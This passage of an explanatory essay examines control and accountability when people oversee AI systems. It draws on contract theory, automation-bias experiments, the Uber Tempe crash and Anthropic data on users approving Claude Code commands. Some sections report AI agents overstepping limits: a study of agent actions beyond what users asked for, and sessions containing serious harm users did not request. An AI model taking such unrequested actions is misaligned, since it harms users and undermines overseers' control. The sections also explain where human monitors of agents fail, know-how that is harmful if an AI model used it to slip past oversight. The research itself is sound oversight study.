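The bank's manager has no control over the supermarket, but in a year when the bank has an incident, her pay differs by $33,000 depending on whether the supermarket has one too. This protects her from bad luck, because if both firms have an incident, the update was probably flawed, whereas an incident at the bank alone points to careless testing. Tying her pay to the supermarket's results therefore serves the purpose of the controllability principle, although it violates the principle's wording.

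The bank also saves money. If it could see her effort, it would pay her a flat $100,000. Because it cannot, it must pay a careful manager more on average to make up for the risk, $840 more if it looks only at its own results and $640 more if it considers both firms. She is equally satisfied on average under either contract.

Under this arrangement, however, the manager gains when the supermarket has an incident, whether or not the bank has one. If she discovers a flaw in the update, she has a financial reason not to warn the supermarket. A contract that measures her effort more accurately could therefore make applicants less safe.

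Companies seldom judge managers by such comparisons, and *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting* (2014) treats this as a puzzle to explain. The principle also has limits. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring brings no gain if the worker does not mind risk. An informative measure is also useless if the employer would want to cut pay in response but already pays nothing. Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb point out that the original proof covers only small changes in effort, whereas a manager might skip testing altogether. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) provides a condition that covers such large changes.

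Employers can also learn about effort by investigating what went wrong. In another of Holmstrom's examples, a machine can break down because of a part that the repairman maintains or a part that he cannot affect. He should earn more if the part he cannot affect failed. If nobody can tell which part failed, it costs the employer more to get the same effort. So an investigation that distinguishes a flawed update from careless testing can benefit both the bank and its manager, even if the bank investigates only after something goes wrong. Unlike the comparison with the supermarket, an investigation gives the manager no reason to hope for trouble elsewhere.

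### Making managers answer for more

In Holmstrom's model, the worker decides only how hard to work. Real managers can also ask for help, share information and persuade others to change what they do. The management scholar Robert Simons argues that companies can encourage such behavior by making managers answer for more than they control.

*Accountability and Control as Catalysts for Strategic Exploration and Exploitation* (Simons, 2010) reports field studies in which people were, in most situations, held accountable for more than they controlled. Accountability and control matched closely only in a small number of tasks and functions, where people were exploiting what the company already did well. Simons calls the difference the "Entrepreneurial Gap" and attributes it to senior managers' desire for innovation. The managers used the gap to change strategy, improve customer satisfaction or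 get people to work across departments.

strategy+business, a management magazine, describes two of the cases. Executives at one company broadened the accountability of group heads, who had previously answered only for narrow measures of transaction volume, and this forced them to innovate. Executives at a technology startup did the reverse. They narrowed managers' responsibilities and defined strict roles, because they wanted lower costs and more efficient operations.

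If the bank's manager must answer for every wrongful rejection, even those caused by the supplier's flaws, she has a reason to ask the supplier how it tested the update and to exchange information with the supermarket. The contract that compares the two firms discourages that exchange. An organization that wants its staff to cooperate may therefore prefer a broad, shared measure to one that isolates each person's effort.

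Simons does not think that accountability can exceed control without limit. *Designing High-Performance Jobs* (2005), a summary of one of his articles, explains that a job has to balance:

control + support = accountability + influence

An employee can be held accountable for more than she controls if she has enough support to make up the difference. Support is the help she can expect from outside her own unit. Influence here means how far her job requires her to win over people she has no authority over, so it adds to the demands on her.

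This condition is hard to meet in AI supply chains. Within one company, senior managers can tell other departments to help, but the bank's manager depends on a supplier that does not answer to her superiors and may want to keep its tests secret. If the supplier refuses to help, she is still accountable but lacks the support she needs. In addition, Simons studied strategy and innovation, so his findings do not show that the gap between accountability and control reduces harm. His approach seems better suited to finding unknown flaws, which requires initiative and cooperation, than to routine work with a well-tested system.

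### Stress, unfairness and passing on the risk

The main objections to holding people accountable for what they don't control are that it causes stress, is unfair and leads them to pass risks on to others. Besides harming workers' well-being, stress could reduce safety if it leads them to make more mistakes or quit. Simons's balance suggests that support could relieve some of this stress.

The unfairness objection is stronger outside Holmstrom's model than inside it. Holmstrom writes that the worker carries "excess responsibility" for the outcome, but the worker in his model can turn down the job, and the employer has to pay him for the additional risk. A hospital that suddenly makes its night doctor answer for a tool he cannot question may offer him nothing in return. Higher pay might compensate him for lost income, but hardly for public blame over a death he could not have prevented.

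Grote and colleagues cite an argument that people with both control and accountability are more willing to accept risk instead of transferring it to others. It also seems plausible that people who are accountable for something they cannot control are less willing to accept risk. A doctor who must answer for a tool he cannot control might order a second scan for every patient, and a software firm in the same position might write disclaimers that make its customers answer for every error. These steps would reduce the doctor's and the firm's own exposure without improving the tool.

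These objections are strongest when people can do almost nothing to reduce the harm, and weaker when people have partial control and could do more with it.

### Developers with partial control

Grote and colleagues say that people should answer only for what they control, but their own scheme makes developers accountable for highly autonomous systems under partial control. They also note that developers may have to answer for bias in their systems even though developers often rely on internet training data they cannot control.

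The two positions are compatible only on a broad reading of the controllability principle. If the engineers of the diagnostic tool can make missed tumours less likely by testing it every day, then missed tumours are some evidence of how much effort they made. Under the informativeness principle, that is enough for the result to count when judging the engineers. It should count for less when there is evidence of another cause, such as a faulty scanner.

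It also matters which decisions the engineers control. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They stress that a person or group can lose control at one level and keep it at another. The engineers may be unable to predict a particular diagnosis but still able to withdraw the tool.

One way to hold them accountable without blaming them for bad luck is to ask whether they used the control they had. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests that accountability is clear when people can prove that they met reasonable control obligations at the critical stage. The engineers might show the results of their daily tests, the limits they set, and any warnings they gave to management. If they warned that the tool was missing tumours and the executives kept it in use, the executives are mainly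 responsible for the later misses. If the engineers never ran the tests, they cannot excuse themselves by saying that the tool was unpredictable.

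## Whether control lets users catch AI errors

A radiologist who is allowed to overrule a diagnostic tool can prevent harm only if she notices when the tool is wrong. In experiments, people with full authority to reject an AI system's output often miss its errors, contrary to the theory's assumption that control enables users to catch them. How many they miss depends heavily on the task.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

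*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) assumes that human oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and it names four conditions that the person in charge must meet. Causal power means she can change the system's behavior or its effects. Epistemic access means she knows enough to recognize a risk and what would avert it. Self-control means she can decide on an action and carry it out, so she has to be alert and free to act. Fitting intentions mean she wants to reduce the risk.

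Causal power and epistemic access together are roughly what Grote and colleagues mean by control. Self-control is a further condition, because a radiologist may understand a tool and be able to overrule it, yet be too tired to look properly. Accountability should supply the fourth condition, fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control.

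Each condition can fail while the radiologist keeps her formal authority. She lacks causal power if the hospital has already sent the patient home by the time she objects. Sterz and colleagues call such a choice a "pseudo-option", like a stop button that doesn't work. She lacks epistemic access if she has one minute per scan and sees only a percentage. Self-control fails when the work is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, as it might while supervising a fleet of self-driving cars. Intentions can fail when they conflict with another part of the job. A hiring manager, for example, may be able to correct the software's unfairness only by inviting applicants who look weaker, while her employer wants her to invite only the strongest.

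The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), an EU watchdog, describes several cases in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). From 2017, police officers in Durham, England, used software that rated suspects' risk of reoffending. The officers had the final say on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the rating. Boeing 737 MAX pilots had too little information and training, so they struggled to override an automated system that pushed the plane's nose down. This contributed to two fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019. The EDPS adds that people may not dare to overrule a recommendation that could later prove correct.

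### Experiments with wrong advice

In 2021, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university, to predict other people's maths test results from short profiles. The students could get advice from a statistical model or from other people, and the researchers told them both were equally accurate. When students had to accept the advice unchanged, 66% chose the model. Letting them adjust the advice raised this share by 7 percentage points and made them more confident. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate (*Putting a Human in the Loop*, Oxford Law Blogs). Students were also less likely to correct large errors than small ones.

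*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes the best-known medical experiment, a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

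These numbers probably overstate the danger in practice. The researchers invented the suggestions, made them wrong far more often than a real product's would be, and used readings that affected no patient. The study also compared results with right and wrong advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without any advice.

A later study that Sánchez covers does include that comparison. Ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to flag, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. This is the omission error that Skitka described in pilots. The breast-screening study was small, however, and its cases were deliberately chosen to include many AI errors.

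Training does not reliably prevent such mistakes. In another trial, 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI reasoned worse when a language model gave them faulty suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped. The problem also extends to human advice, since the same wrong advice misled physicians about equally whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert.

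The largest of these experiments shows which errors people miss. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) showed 2,784 people ten tables from company reports, each with a figure for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves, and participants had to say whether each one was right. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

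Participants caught 82% of errors with wrong digits and about 77% of errors where the figure came from the wrong table cell. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count, even though every screen showed those rules. Everyone had the same authority to reject a figure, so the difference must come from epistemic access, meaning their ability to tell whether a figure was wrong.

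Beck and colleagues also randomly required some participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. This made people reject fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Participants who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier caught more errors than those who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate 10% made no meaningful difference.

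### Whether explanations help

Explanations should help people catch errors if they miss them because they do not understand the system's output. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with high school graduates who could not check the answers themselves. They judged a language model's answers to difficult science and maths problems from an engineering college entrance exam. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned money for each correct judgement. Some also saw the model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering.

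| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% | 54% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 45% | 60% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 48% | 56% |
| Arguments for the answer | 75% | 42% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 53% | 60% |

The study reports the figures in the first and last columns, and the middle column follows from them because half the answers were right. Reasoning traces and one-sided arguments made people accept more answers, which helped when the answer was right but not when it was wrong. The group that saw arguments for and against rejected the largest share of wrong answers, 53% compared with 47% in the group that saw no reasoning or arguments. With 25 people in each group, even that difference could be due to chance.

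Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found a similar result with 320 people. Participants read a short profile and guessed, for example, whether a student had passed a class. Adding an explanation to the AI's prediction did not make them more accurate. Neutrally worded explanations made them follow the prediction more often, whether it was right or wrong.

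Explanations worked much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used logic questions from the American law school admission test. When the AI's prediction was wrong, people still answered correctly 27.5% of the time if they saw only the prediction, and 47.5% of the time if they also saw its explanation. Overall accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people checked factual claims with the source documents in front of them. Explanations did not increase over-reliance, and people often used the documents to spot persuasive but misleading explanations.

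Readers can check each step of an explanation for a logic question using only the question itself, and they can check a factual claim against source documents. But the high school graduates could not work through the physics, and nobody can tell from a student's profile whether the student passed. So explanations seem to help when users can check them against something else. The experiments also differ in other ways, though, and none tested this directly.

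### Supervising AI agents

An AI agent that writes software may ask its user dozens of times a day for permission to run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of these requests. This isn't necessarily careless, since most requests are probably safe. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before it starts work, which suggests they think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones.

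Anthropic also ran a controlled test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. They rejected six commands that the automated check allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone.

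Anthropic published these results to justify making the automated check the default in its own product, and the testers were not working on code they cared about. Weaker evidence from real use also favors the automated check. Among sessions that the company's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, people who approve commands manually may do different work than those who use the automated check. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

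Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from new users. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching the agent and interrupting it. The data do not show whether they interrupt before harm occurs.

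Watching an agent also has limits. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, found that practitioners understand agents mainly through the output they can see, and know less about what data an agent uses or why it acts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 203 developers, found that 61% of those who carefully review most or all of an agent's code still often approve some kinds of action without a close look. Reviewing the code may not reveal that an agent deleted a file or exposed a password. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without a close look more often than others did.

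Setting rules in advance could spare users from constant requests, but it may also lead them to block fewer of the actions they didn't ask for. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. People who approved every action blocked 60% of the seven. Those who wrote their own rules blocked 40%, mostly because their rules told the agent to ask them and they then said yes. For a third group, a model handled routine actions and passed on the rest, including all seven. This group faced ten requests instead of 18 but blocked 54%, so fewer requests did not make them more careful in this short session. Some approvals were not really mistakes, since most people were happy for the agent to call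 the airport and confirm a flight.

### When a human check improves the result

Doctors who work with AI can outperform doctors who work without it. Sánchez cites a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which AI-supported reading of mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading by two radiologists. This shows the value of adding AI to human readers, but it provides little evidence about the value of letting humans overrule AI. Measuring that requires comparing the AI system alone with the same system under human control.

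In a trial with 50 physicians, those with ordinary resources scored 74% on written cases, and those who could also use GPT-4, an older model, scored 76%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians did worse than the model even when they could use it and had full control.

Simple arithmetic explains how this can happen. Suppose an AI system is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but also spoils a share f of its correct answers. Review reduces the number of errors only if

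e × c > (1 − e) × f

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against rejected 53% of wrong answers and 32% of right ones. If they could replace every wrong answer they rejected with a right one, which is a generous assumption, but lost every right answer they rejected, their review would help only when the AI system was wrong more than about 38% of the time. With half of 1,000 answers wrong, they would fix about 265 and spoil about 160. With only 100 wrong, they would fix 53 and spoil about 290. As AI systems improve, reviewers must become more selective about which answers they reject for their review to help.

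A reviewer who raises many false alarms can still be worth having, because rejecting a safe command may waste a minute, while approving a dangerous one may erase a database. But the reviewer must catch a fair share of the dangerous commands, and after 50 requests Anthropic's testers caught almost none.

Control is most likely to improve outcomes when the user can check the output against independent evidence, has time to do so, and faces few enough decisions to take each one seriously. Without these conditions, giving the user the final say may not add much protection. Developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues wanted agents whose actions they could limit, observe and reverse, which would also let users correct a careless approval.

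Individual users cannot detect some AI failures, however careful they are. Hundreds of American hospitals used software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. As Sánchez points out, doctors see alerts one patient at a time and cannot judge how a system performs across thousands. Someone has to compare its results across many patients and have the power to correct or withdraw it.

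## Whether being held to account makes users more careful

A radiologist who could catch a tool's mistakes may still not look for them. Grote and colleagues theorize that she will look if she expects to be held accountable for the diagnosis. Psychologists have tested this idea for decades, first with ordinary judgments and later with judgments made using automated aids. Accountability made people more careful in some of these experiments, but in others it had no measurable effect or made their judgment worse.

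### When accountability improves thinking

Early experiments had mixed results, so Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed them in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* to find out when accountability reduces biases and when it makes them worse. Accountability works best when people learn of it before they decide, do not know what their audience thinks, and expect to be asked how they reached the decision.

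If the radiologist must explain her diagnosis to the head of her department and knows that he admires the tool, it is easiest for her to agree with the tool. If she does not know his opinion, she has to prepare for objections from either side, which Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism". But if she learns only after making the diagnosis that she must explain it, she has already committed to an answer and will probably look for reasons to defend it.

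Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that people also need to respect the audience they answer to, and that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment and some make it worse. In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers cite experiments in which accountable people became more defensive, put more money into failing projects, or paid more attention to nearly useless information. Hall (2015) cites a study that linked accountability to more age stereotyping, which suggests that holding recruiters accountable may not make them fairer.

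Workplaces rarely meet all these conditions. Wilkins (2019) points out in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* that people usually know who they answer to. They often know that person's views too. A hospital that has just bought a diagnostic tool, for example, has probably made its opinion of the tool clear.

### Process and outcome accountability

Under process accountability, the radiologist has to justify how she reached her diagnosis, for example by showing that she studied the scan before seeing the tool's result. Under outcome accountability, the hospital judges her by how many of her diagnoses were correct.

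Tetlock and Mellers describe problems with both outcome and process accountability. Outcome accountability tempts people to manipulate the results. When the food company H. J. Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before, managers shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services before receiving them. Process accountability can become a ritual. The radiologist might tick a box marked "independently reviewed" for every scan, whether or not she had looked at it. A hospital might notice if it later compared her diagnoses with biopsy results.

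Experiments do not show that holding people accountable for outcomes is generally better or worse than holding them accountable for process. Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici (2022), in *The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance*, combined nine experiments and found that outcome accountability improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations more than process accountability, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People did better under outcome accountability on complex tasks, by 0.48 standard deviations, and under process accountability on simple tasks, by 0.96.

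The split between simple and complex tasks is less reliable than these figures suggest. Only three of the experiments used simple tasks, and one of those asked people to invent ideas for a new product, which many would call complex. Results also varied widely within each category. The paper's list of experiments gives the same two group sizes, 207 and 215, for both a forecasting tournament and an unrelated computer simulation. The listed sizes add up to 1,362 participants, but the paper reports 1,080, so at least one entry is probably wrong.

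*The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) reports three studies in which process accountability improved judgment on relatively simple tasks, but this advantage did not extend to more complex ones. This does not show that outcome accountability is better for complex work.

Checking an applicant's licence against the software's rating is simple, so asking recruiters how they checked may work well. Interpreting an unclear scan is harder, so the hospital might do better to look at results too. Both suggestions are extrapolations, since none of the nine experiments seems to have asked people to check an automated aid.

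### Pilots and students with automated aids

People often put in less effort when they share a task with others. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, suggests that they may treat a computer as another member of the group and leave part of the responsibility to it. If so, holding them accountable for the result should make them more careful.

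Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in 2000 with students in a simulated cockpit. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. According to Cummings, accountability reduced both omission errors (missing problems) and commission errors (following false instructions). A drop in both is stronger evidence than a drop in one, because students who only became quicker to act would miss fewer problems but follow more false instructions. The students probably got better at telling real problems from false ones.

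Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, found something similar with 52 students in a simulated combat task. An automated aid helped them identify targets and was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable.

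In *Automation Bias*, by contrast, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making some professional pilots accountable in a flight simulator had no significant effect on their performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable did better, whether or not the experiment had made them accountable. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996), which summarizes the pilot study and a parallel one with students, reports that in both, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

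These findings do not show that feeling accountable made pilots check their instruments more. Conscientious pilots may be more likely to do both, and pilots who remember checking everything may be more likely to say they felt accountable. An airline that wants more checking cannot simply order its pilots to feel accountable. Selecting conscientious pilots might work better, though the studies did not test that either.

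### Responsibility and warnings in hiring

*Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment much closer to the recruiter's job. The researchers asked 93 people, most of them psychology students, to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. A dashboard rated the applicants, supposedly using AI. For each job, it overrated two people who lacked an essential qualification and underrated one whose academic title it did not recognize. Participants could find these mistakes only by opening the applicants' pages.

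A control group received basic instructions. A second group also read how the system calculated its ratings, that similar systems had made errors, and that they should check all relevant information. A third group read that European data protection law obliged them to verify the ratings, that they were responsible for the choice, and that they would have to answer questions about their reasoning afterwards.

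For the first job, people who had read about errors opened an average of 15.2 pages of detailed information about the applicants, compared with 8.3 in the control group. The responsibility group opened 10.5, which was not significantly more than the control group. For the second job, again only the error group looked further into the records than the control group.

But the extra checking did not measurably improve people's choices. All three groups picked between 4.1 and 4.5 of the five best applicants on average, and the differences could be due to chance. The error group still rated its own decisions more highly than the control group did. The task may have been too easy to show an improvement, since even the control group got most choices right.

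The experiment also does not rule out a real effect of responsibility. With about 30 people per group, the results for the first job are compatible with anything from four fewer detail pages to eight more. An increase of eight would nearly double the control group's figure.

Kupfer and colleagues suggest that holding students responsible failed because they were responsible for their decision and not for how they reached it. This only partly fits the study's instructions, because the responsibility group also expected questions about its reasoning. Their other explanation seems more plausible. Students in a laboratory already expect researchers to evaluate them, so the control group may have felt responsible too.

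### Sharing staff with an AI partner

Accountability can also change what people do without improving the overall result. Wilkins had 40 students each run a simulated hospital while an AI agent ran another. Each side scored a point for every patient it treated and could lend doctors, nurses or surgeons to the other. The agent returned favours, so it shared about as readily as the student did.

Half the students expected an expert to interview them about their strategy. Wilkins told the other half that a hard drive had broken and that the computer was not recording anything.

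| Average per student | Expected an interview | Believed nothing was recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Staff lent to the agent | 13.9 | 9.3 |
| Patients the student treated | 79.6 | 82.6 |
| Patients the agent treated | 58.0 | 53.2 |
| Patients treated in total | 137.6 | 135.8 |

The accountable students were more generous and treated fewer patients themselves, while the agent treated more. The total number of patients treated did not differ significantly. Accountable students also took longer over their decisions, according to the published version of the experiment, *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing* (León, Chiou and Wilkins, 2021). Perhaps they shared more because generosity is easy to defend in an interview. Nobody had asked them to catch the agent's mistakes, so we can learn little about oversight from the experiment.

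### Money at stake

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether money makes people more careful with bad advice. Participants answered six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong.

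In three of the experiments, with about 2,500 people in total, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and lost nothing if they declined to answer. In the first two, people could ask for the AI's advice, and in the third it appeared automatically.

| Experiment | AI advice | Correct, no money at stake | Correct, money at stake | Declined, no money at stake | Declined, money at stake |
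|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | None | 28% | 33% | 17% | 21% |
| First | On request | 10% | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| Second | None | 28% | 27% | 32% | 41% |
| Second | On request | 11% | 16% | 2% | 8% |
| Third | None | 27% | 27% | 35% | 39% |
| Third | Automatic | 7% | 14% | 1% | 7% |

Money made people with AI advice more accurate in all three experiments, and when the advice was optional, they asked for it less often. But they still did much worse than people who had no AI advice.

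They also answered when declining would have left them with more money. In the second experiment, people with both AI advice and money at stake were right 16% of the time, declined 8% of the time and were wrong 76% of the time. Each right answer earned 10 cents and each wrong one lost 10 cents, so they lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions. People without AI advice lost about 3 cents.

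Confidence probably explains much of this. Under these rules, answering pays only if a person is more likely to be right than wrong. In the first experiment, people with AI advice and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, so they must have expected to gain by answering. They had a reason to avoid errors but did not recognize when they were making them. Bigger stakes might not help much if people remain that confident.

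### Why a bet is not an explanation

Marcoccia and colleagues compare their cash stakes with the accountability in Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment. Both give people a reason to be accurate. But a payment rule doesn't require anyone to explain themselves to a forum or answer its questions, as Bovens's definition of accountability does.

Having to defend an answer could change how people think. Someone who will lose 10 cents for a wrong answer only needs to decide whether she is probably right, but someone who must defend her answer also needs reasons that will hold up to questions. While looking for them, she may discover that she has none. If a film fan has to explain why she thinks the uniform is red, "the AI said so" will not satisfy an audience that wants to know what she remembers.

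People who must justify their answers may also be rewarded for a respectable argument even when the answer is wrong, whereas a cash incentive rewards any correct answer, including one based on a hunch they cannot explain. The stakes experiments show that consequences can change how people use AI, but they therefore cannot show what an interview, an audit or a manager's questions would do. Marcoccia and colleagues say the effect of larger or reputational stakes is unknown.

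Small payments have a mixed record even as incentives. The bonus in Beck and colleagues' emissions experiment had little effect. Marcoccia and colleagues cite experiments by Shaw and Nave in which people who consulted an AI that made errors became less accurate but more confident, and incentives did not eliminate this pattern.

### What could reconcile the results

Some people already feel accountable before an experiment starts. Airline pilots answer to their employers and regulators, so having to explain themselves to a researcher as well may add little. Wilkins's control group, however, believed that nobody would see what they did. The difference between Wilkins's two groups was therefore unusually large, and it partly measures the effect of being observed rather than of having to explain. This implies that accountability would help most where users currently answer to nobody, and that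 more of it may do little for a radiologist who is already closely supervised.

The experiments also differ in how easily people could find errors. In the simulators, people could spot a false instruction by glancing at a reliable gauge. Kupfer's participants had to open page after page without knowing what might be wrong, unless they had read the warning. The film fans had no reliable source in front of them. Accountability seems to help most when extra effort lets people check effectively, as the product reading of alignment would predict.

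Knowing that a system makes mistakes may help make users more careful. Kupfer and colleagues describe an earlier flight simulation in which people who had learned about automation bias and were encouraged to verify the aid did better than people who were only prompted to verify it. Working in pairs did not help. In other studies, people who had seen a system fail during training relied on it less afterwards. An employer could combine knowledge of errors with accountability by showing recruiters real examples of the software's mistakes and then asking how they checked for them, but none of these experiments tested that combination.

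This explanation came after the results, and the studies differ in too many ways to confirm it. A direct test would vary accountability and access to reliable evidence separately, to show whether accountability helps only people who have that evidence.

### When following the AI is the safer choice

An accountable user may ask which decision is easier to defend instead of which is more likely to be right. A radiologist who follows an AI tool when it is wrong can say that the hospital chose it, but if she overrules it when it is right, she has only her own judgment to cite.

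Suppose she thinks the tool is wrong with probability p. Let F be the blame she expects for following a wrong result, and O the blame for overruling a right one. Overruling carries less expected blame if

p × F > (1 − p) × O

which is the same as p > O/(O + F). If both mistakes bring equal blame, she overrules the tool whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. If overruling a correct result brings four times as much blame, she follows the tool unless she is at least 80% sure that it is wrong. If the hospital instead blames her nine times as much for following a wrong result, she overrules it at anything above 10%, and many patients with healthy lungs may get unnecessary tests.

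She has not become any better at reading scans in either case. Tetlock and Mellers make a similar point about intelligence analysts who look for secret nuclear weapons programmes. Equally skilled analysts will make different errors depending on whether they believe their superiors fear false alarms or missed threats more. Pressure cannot remove all errors when the evidence is ambiguous. Accountability therefore protects patients only if the blame for each mistake roughly matches the harm it does.

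The experiments on automated aids did not measure whether people follow a machine because that is easier to defend, but the idea has indirect support. *Do the Right Thing*, a simulation with staff from advertising agencies, found that accountability can lead managers to favour information acceptable to the people they answer to over the most accurate information. The typing requirement in Beck and colleagues' experiment also made disagreeing with the machine harder than agreeing, though by adding work rather than blame, and it led people to reject fewer figures.

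Many workplaces may create the same imbalance by asking for a written reason only when someone overrules the software. A hospital could instead question the radiologist about a random sample of scans, including ones where she agreed with the tool. She would know in advance that she might have to explain any of her readings, but not which ones, so she couldn't avoid questions by agreeing with the tool.

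## When control and accountability fall on different people

Asking a radiologist about a random sample of her scans protects patients only if she could have caught the AI tool's mistakes. If she could not, the hospital is holding her accountable for something she does not control, while the software firm that does control it may not be accountable to anyone. Accidents, experiments and laws provide many examples of this mismatch, but it is harder to show that the mismatch makes harm more likely than to show that it exists.

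### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the moral and legal blame even if she had limited control over the system. The failure then appears to be her fault rather than the technology's. The title compares the operator, who shields the technology from blame, to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

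One of Elish's cases is a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

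| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looked down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The system detected Herzberg, but it never recognized her as a pedestrian or predicted her path |
| 1.2 | The system determined that a crash was imminent, and its design left the response to the operator |
| About 1 | The operator looked up |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

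Uber had made several choices that left the operator as the last safeguard. It had turned off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. It had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. A camera filmed the operators, but the company rarely checked whether they followed its procedures.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing causes. Its chairman called the crash "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber, but they charged the operator with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment and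 received three years' supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

The operator was partly to blame. The NTSB found that if she had been paying attention, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. She had some control and gave it up when she chose to watch her phone. But the NTSB also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber was in a much better position than she was to guard against it.

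The threat of prosecution did not keep the operator watching the road. After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in each car, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and left the factory-fitted automatic braking switched on. The operator could not have made these changes, so punishing her could not have fixed the weaknesses they addressed. Uber made the changes without facing charges, perhaps because the publicity and the investigation were enough. A moral crumple zone therefore doesn't always stop a company from improving its system.

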